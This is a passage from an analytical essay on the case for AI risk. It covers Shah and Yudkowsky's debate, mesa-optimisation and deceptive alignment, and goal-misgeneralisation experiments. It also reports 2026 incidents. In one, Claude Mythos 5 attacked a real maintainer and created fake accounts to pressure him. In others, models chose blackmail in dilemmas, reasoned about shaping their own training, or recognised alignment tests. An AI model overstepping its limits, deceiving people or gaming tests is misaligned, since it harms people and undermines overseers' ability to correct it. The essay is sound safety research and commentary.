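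Shah stated his own opinion more clearly in comments under his name. He thought people were likely to build goal-directed agents because they want things done and have an economic reason to build systems that find ways of doing them. He did not think that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supported this conclusion. When he wrote his 2018 posts, he doubted that deep reinforcement learning would lead to AGI. He later thought it more likely, which made him more confident that goal-directed systems would be built, though not certain.

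The review also describes a formal result that agents with randomly chosen utility functions tend to seek control over their future. The twitching robot's utility function is therefore unusual. But engineers don't choose utility functions at random. Alex Turner, who proved the result, acknowledged this but thought it didn't matter much.

Shah did not think the ability to plan was enough to make a system dangerous. Google Maps plans routes that people then follow, and it never tries to acquire resources. Another researcher replied that Google Maps works only within the map its makers supply, but that a system able to build its own detailed model of the world would find that resources help with nearly everything.

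### Yudkowsky's case from planning

Yudkowsky gave a stronger argument for the first premise, based on what difficult tasks require. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) records a discussion from late 2021 that began with Shah's draft summary of an earlier debate between Yudkowsky and Ngo. Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "main argument" because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions. Issue #171 of the Alignment Newsletter (2022) used "His argument in this dialogue" instead.

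In Shah's summary, developers will keep improving AI until it either destroys the world or enables somebody to take a drastic step that stops careless developers from destroying it. Both require plans that change the world greatly. To make such a plan, a system must forecast what will happen, notice obstacles and search for ways around them, which Yudkowsky calls consequentialist reasoning. A long list of shallow rules would soon go wrong. Developers keep the systems that do the most impressive things, so they will eventually select for this kind of reasoning. That selection does not determine what the plans aim at.

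Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had illustrated why this ability is hard to confine. A system that plans how to get a laser beam across a room without fog scattering it also has reason to stop people from filling the room with fog. Ngo had suggested a system that only states its plans and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky thought this helped very little, because a plan powerful enough to save the world would be dangerous even if people carried it out.

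Shah said he was in "violent agreement" that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning and that people will build systems that make such plans. This put him closer to the first premise than he had been in 2020, but he was still more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He thought it reasonably likely that the systems' goals would be good enough to avoid catastrophe even without much work on alignment. Partial safeguards could also raise the level of intelligence at which a system becomes lethal. For example, if people carry out the plans, a fatal plan has to be complicated enough that they don't foresee the result. He also expected developers to coordinate to avoid some of the riskiest actions.

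Yudkowsky asked for concrete examples of safe AI that would help with alignment. Shah proposed assistants that label the parts of a neural network in human terms, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs that make it misbehave. Yudkowsky answered that better inspection tools would give stronger evidence that a system was planning to kill people but no way to make it stop. Shah pointed out that developers could train the system on the bad cases they found. Yudkowsky did not expect such training to carry over from weak, safe tasks to powerful ones. He predicted that planning ability would carry over but that corrigibility, a system's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down, would not.

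Shah saw no strong reason to expect either success or failure. He offered cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a partial counterexample. In this approach, a system tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing at first what they are. It asks questions and avoids irreversible actions because doing so serves its objective. Yudkowsky replied that the system would stop accepting correction once it was confident, and that it would end up with the wrong objective if its designers had misjudged how behaviour reveals preferences. Soares added that corrigibility is meant to help people survive that kind of mistake. Shah conceded that his example didn't help with surviving failures, but it did show that a system can pursue an objective effectively and still be careful while it learns what people want.

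Shah told Ngo, "My plan is for the consequentialism to be aimed at good ends." By then Shah and Yudkowsky agreed that powerful AI would plan for outcomes, but disagreed about whether people could get it to plan for the right ones.

### AI agents in 2026

By 2026, people widely used AI agents, which plan and act over many steps to complete a task. The OpenAI models that broke into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network had to choose each action for its effect on later ones. In that sense they were goal-directed, and a twitching robot would be a poor comparison.

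But the outcome they pursued came from the task they had been given. The same model can repair a program in one session and write a report in the next. To find out whether a system has a lasting goal of its own, we would have to check whether it pursues the same outcome when nobody has asked for it or when its instructions conflict with that outcome. Success at a long task does not test this. Seizing more computers might improve a programming agent's chances of finishing, but training may have shaped it to reason only about the code.

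A temporary goal can still be dangerous. An agent that treats a security control as an obstacle may try to get around it, even if the agent will have no use for what it gains once the task is over.

Because current methods produced these agents, which plan for outcomes, defenders of the classic case no longer need the prediction Shah attributed to them, that superintelligence will come from some other method. But if it may come from current methods, they can't ignore what engineers learn by training and correcting today's systems, which is the kind of evidence Garfinkel relied on.

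## The newer argument that training can produce the wrong goals

If dangerous systems can come from current training methods, the case for AI risk needs an account of how training could give a system a goal that nobody chose. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues offered one in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They argued that designers may specify exactly what they want and still get a system that pursues something else, whereas in the classic argument the designers specify a bad goal.

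### How training could produce a second goal

The argument runs as follows:

1. Training is a search. A learning algorithm adjusts a neural network's parameters to raise its score on an objective that the programmers chose.
2. The search may find a network that itself searches. For some tasks, a good way to score well is to consider possible plans, predict their results and pick the best by some internal standard. A network that works this way is a mesa-optimiser, and its internal standard is its mesa-objective.
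3. Nobody writes the mesa-objective. Training favours whatever produces good scores in the training situations, and several different objectives may do that equally well.
4. In a new situation, those objectives may call for different actions. The network still plans competently, but for the wrong result.

Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and gets 1 point for reaching a door. An agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things will score the same. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent will skilfully navigate to the wrong thing.

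Whether a system is an optimiser in this sense depends on what happens inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did all the searching. Saying that the cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap would be as uninformative as the utility function of Shah's twitching robot.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguished inner alignment, which concerns the mesa-objective, from outer alignment, which means matching the training objective to what the programmers want. They were particularly concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser understands the training objective and pursues it only as a means to something else. Such a system would behave well in training, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Garfinkel had found no explanation there of where the bad goal came from, and the new argument supplies one.

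The main illustration is evolution, which selects organisms for passing on their genes. Plants do this through fixed responses, while humans make plans, few of which are about the frequency of their genes. Someone who decides not to have children is using abilities that evolution produced, but does very badly by evolution's standard. Hubinger and colleagues did not expect this analogy to survive intense scrutiny. They offered it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that this can happen. One example doesn't show how often training would do the same, and they described the conditions that produce mesa-optimisers as very poorly understood.

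The argument does not require a sudden jump in capability, and it allows for goals and abilities to develop together. Garfinkel expected a bad goal to become apparent early in that case, but a system that has learned to seek red things causes no problems as long as all the doors are red.

### What Bergal, Shah and Garfinkel thought of it

Bergal, who in issue #108 called mesa-optimisation the best current case for AI risk, did not think anyone had completed the argument. When the reader rgb asked where to find a full version, Bergal answered, "Oh man, I wish", and offered a one-sentence version based on the evolution analogy. Bergal also worried more broadly that people don't understand powerful search processes well enough to be sure they will like what those processes find. As other cases in which something inside a larger process seems to have taken it over, Bergal mentioned selfish genes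 and managers in companies.

Hubinger and colleagues thanked Shah, among others, for comments on earlier drafts. He was cautious rather than dismissive about the finished paper, saying it was "not yet clear" whether mesa-optimisers would arise in practice. In August 2019 he had thought that if current techniques produced AGI within twenty years, it would probably be a mesa-optimiser.

The first of Garfinkel's two doubts was that nobody had worked the case out in enough detail. He still thought it deserved the effort, and wrote in the forum thread that it seemed important to understand what part mesa-optimisation plays in existential risk. He found that arguments of this kind had become more influential than those in *Superintelligence* among the safety researchers he had talked to.

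His second doubt was that a system might learn a wrong goal only because it is too crude to represent the right one, and that with enough training it might end up with the goal people wanted. If he was right, wrong goals should become rarer as systems grow more sophisticated, and a system that understands what people want should not keep doing something else.

### A coin and a misleading guide

Mesa-optimisation is hard to test directly, because researchers would have to find a search process and an objective inside a network. Two groups instead studied how trained systems behave when their surroundings change. They looked for a failure they called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in the new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though the training signal was correct.

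Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random but reachable place. The agent still dodged the hazards competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

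An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it, so the researchers also measured how often it would collect an invisible one. Their agents collected the visible coin slightly more often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later experiment, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A different agent, which kept learning in the new levels without any reward there, did turn back for the coin.

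Langosco and colleagues also tried placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, and the agents became much better at pursuing it. This bears on Garfinkel's second doubt. The original agent had never trained on a level where running right and seeking the coin led to different places. Since the same kind of network could learn to seek the coin, the agent was not too crude to represent the right goal. But the remedy was better training, which is roughly what Garfinkel hoped for.

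In another of their games, an agent needed keys to open chests and got points only for the chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the extra keys were useless, but the agent had learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves and usually collected all of them before opening the remaining chests.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found a case in an agent that another team had built. The agent gets points for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which changes from one round to the next. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres correctly, and the agent learns to follow it. The researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always goes in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed the new bot and kept losing points, scoring far below zero, even though it could observe its own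 rewards and could have started exploring for the right order. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and scored about zero, which was better than when it followed the wrong bot.

Neither group's definition of goal misgeneralisation requires an inner optimiser. Langosco and colleagues compare the probability of an agent's path τ under two explanations: p_agt(τ) averages over agents that pursue various possible rewards, and p_dev(τ) averages over devices that follow a policy without optimising anything. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment but p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average, meaning its path looks more like the pursuit of some goal than a fixed routine. Shah and colleagues require that the system could easily achieve the intended goal in the new situation but behaves in a way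 that fits some other goal. They state that the system need not represent a goal internally or desire to pursue it.

A rule such as "run right and jump over things" would therefore be enough for CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the trained agent that chooses moves had learned a direction, while the part that estimates future reward had learned a location, so the agent had no single consistent aim.

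The experiments confirm the third and fourth steps of the 2019 argument, but not the second. A system trained with correct rewards can still competently do the wrong thing, but neither experiment shows that the system was searching for ways to achieve an objective of its own.

### Language models in 2026

The game-playing agents understood very little, so Garfinkel could reasonably have expected more capable systems to do better. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested how far good behaviour carries over between situations in large language models. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model can advance its assigned goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option about 22 per cent of the time.

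The researchers first trained the model on roughly 10,000 very similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, it fell to about 3 per cent, and more data of that kind reduced it to about 1 per cent. They got the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much data by training the model to advise *people* facing a dilemma. This model also did better on a broader set of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models.

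Crudeness doesn't explain these failures well. In one transcript, a model wrote that its plan could count as blackmail, then put its assigned goal first. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame gaps in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and did not cover models acting through software tools. That resembles the missing coins in CoinRun. In a related experiment, reported in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical training in good behaviour. The models adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

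Garfinkel's hope that more training would lead to the right goal also assumes that the system doesn't interfere with its training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) reviewed transcripts of the language model GLM-5.3 for the safety organisation Apollo Research. The model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that training might reinforce its current behaviour and make later models do the same, and it took this into account when deciding how to act.

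A deceptively aligned system would need to reason in this way. But GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, so the transcripts show the reasoning needed for deceptive alignment without the bad goal. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of "metagaming", or reasoning about what a test or training exercise rewards. OpenAI describes how a model that does this may recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction.

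The clearest evidence against Garfinkel's second doubt comes from an accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. The institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, with internet access and its cyber safeguards turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted.

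Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

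Mythos 5 could evidently represent the right rule, because it stated the rule when asked. It also gave bad justifications for its behaviour. For example, it often took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid justifications that the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of general ability does not explain them.

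Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They had little information about the training and relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused its actions. The incident also does not show that Mythos 5 had a lasting goal of its own. The researchers think it was probably trying to complete its assigned task. That is still a failure of learned goals, because its developers wanted it to complete tasks within limits and it exceeded them.

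### Learning from the failures

Garfinkel could point out that people found all these problems while the damage was still small. Researchers then studied the causes, and some of the remedies worked, which is the trial and error he was relying on. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, across 100 simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 per cent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

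But the newer Anthropic models also recognised much more often that they were being tested for alignment, whereas Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better goals and how much from better recognition of tests. Kutasov and colleagues describe a similar danger in training a model on situations that closely resemble the test. The test result improves but the wider problem remains, and trial and error works poorly because developers have lost a way of detecting the problem.

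It also requires a failure that people can survive. One of Shah and colleagues' agents earned points by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. As the agent became good at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees, earned almost nothing for a long time and eventually learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could not recover.

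### Acting on an incomplete argument

In 2020 none of this evidence from language models existed, and people had to decide whether to commit money and careers based on an unfinished argument. Garfinkel thought working out the newer arguments was worth effective altruists' time, but that people without a particular aptitude for AI should not necessarily move into the field. He also called it a moral outrage that the world had spent less on AI safety and governance than on the film *The Boss Baby*.

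Bergal thought there was reason to worry even without a solid argument. No technology has yet caused an existential catastrophe, so someone who thinks of AI only as a new technology may find the danger extremely implausible. Bergal proposed also thinking of it as a new intelligent species, since humans have driven less intelligent species to extinction. The reader rgb objected that orangutans, octopuses and New Caledonian crows are intelligent and threaten nobody. A class limited to species at least as intelligent as humans is so small that it is hard to know how strong a prior it supports. Bergal accepted the narrower class and still thought it supported at least some chance of disaster.

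The comparison gives some reason not to start from a probability near zero, but it doesn't help much in choosing a number. It also assumes that AI will, like a species, have its own aims that conflict with ours. The argument from mesa-optimisation was supposed to show how that could happen, so the comparison and that argument are less independent than they seem.

Garfinkel worried more generally about replacing one argument with another. He warned in one of his slides that if people had failed until recently to notice important problems with the classic arguments, they should also doubt their ability to assess new ones. The danger is justification drift, in which a conclusion stays the same while the reasons for it change. People who already believe that AI is dangerous may accept a new argument too easily because it lets them keep that belief.

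Wei Dai objected to this slide, saying that people had noticed the flaws earlier. Dai had been pessimistic about AI, but mostly for reasons that the classic arguments did not capture. The published arguments could therefore change without people like him changing their reasons for concern. Max Daniel, another participant, thought some people had raised new concerns, while others, such as Christiano, might only have been explaining publicly what they had always believed.

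Drift is a reason to check the new argument separately, and some of its supporters made that possible by saying in advance what to look for. Hubinger and colleagues described the red doors example in 2019. Two years later, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find yellow lines in a maze, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The game with the keys and chests also came from a 2019 proposal.

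A person can also check for drift by asking whether they became less confident in their conclusion when their original reasons for it weakened. Garfinkel did become less confident. Sammy Martin recalled him saying in the interview that his estimate of the risk had dropped by an order of magnitude, which would put his earlier estimate between 1 and 10 per cent. Garfinkel replied that these numbers sounded "pretty reasonable".
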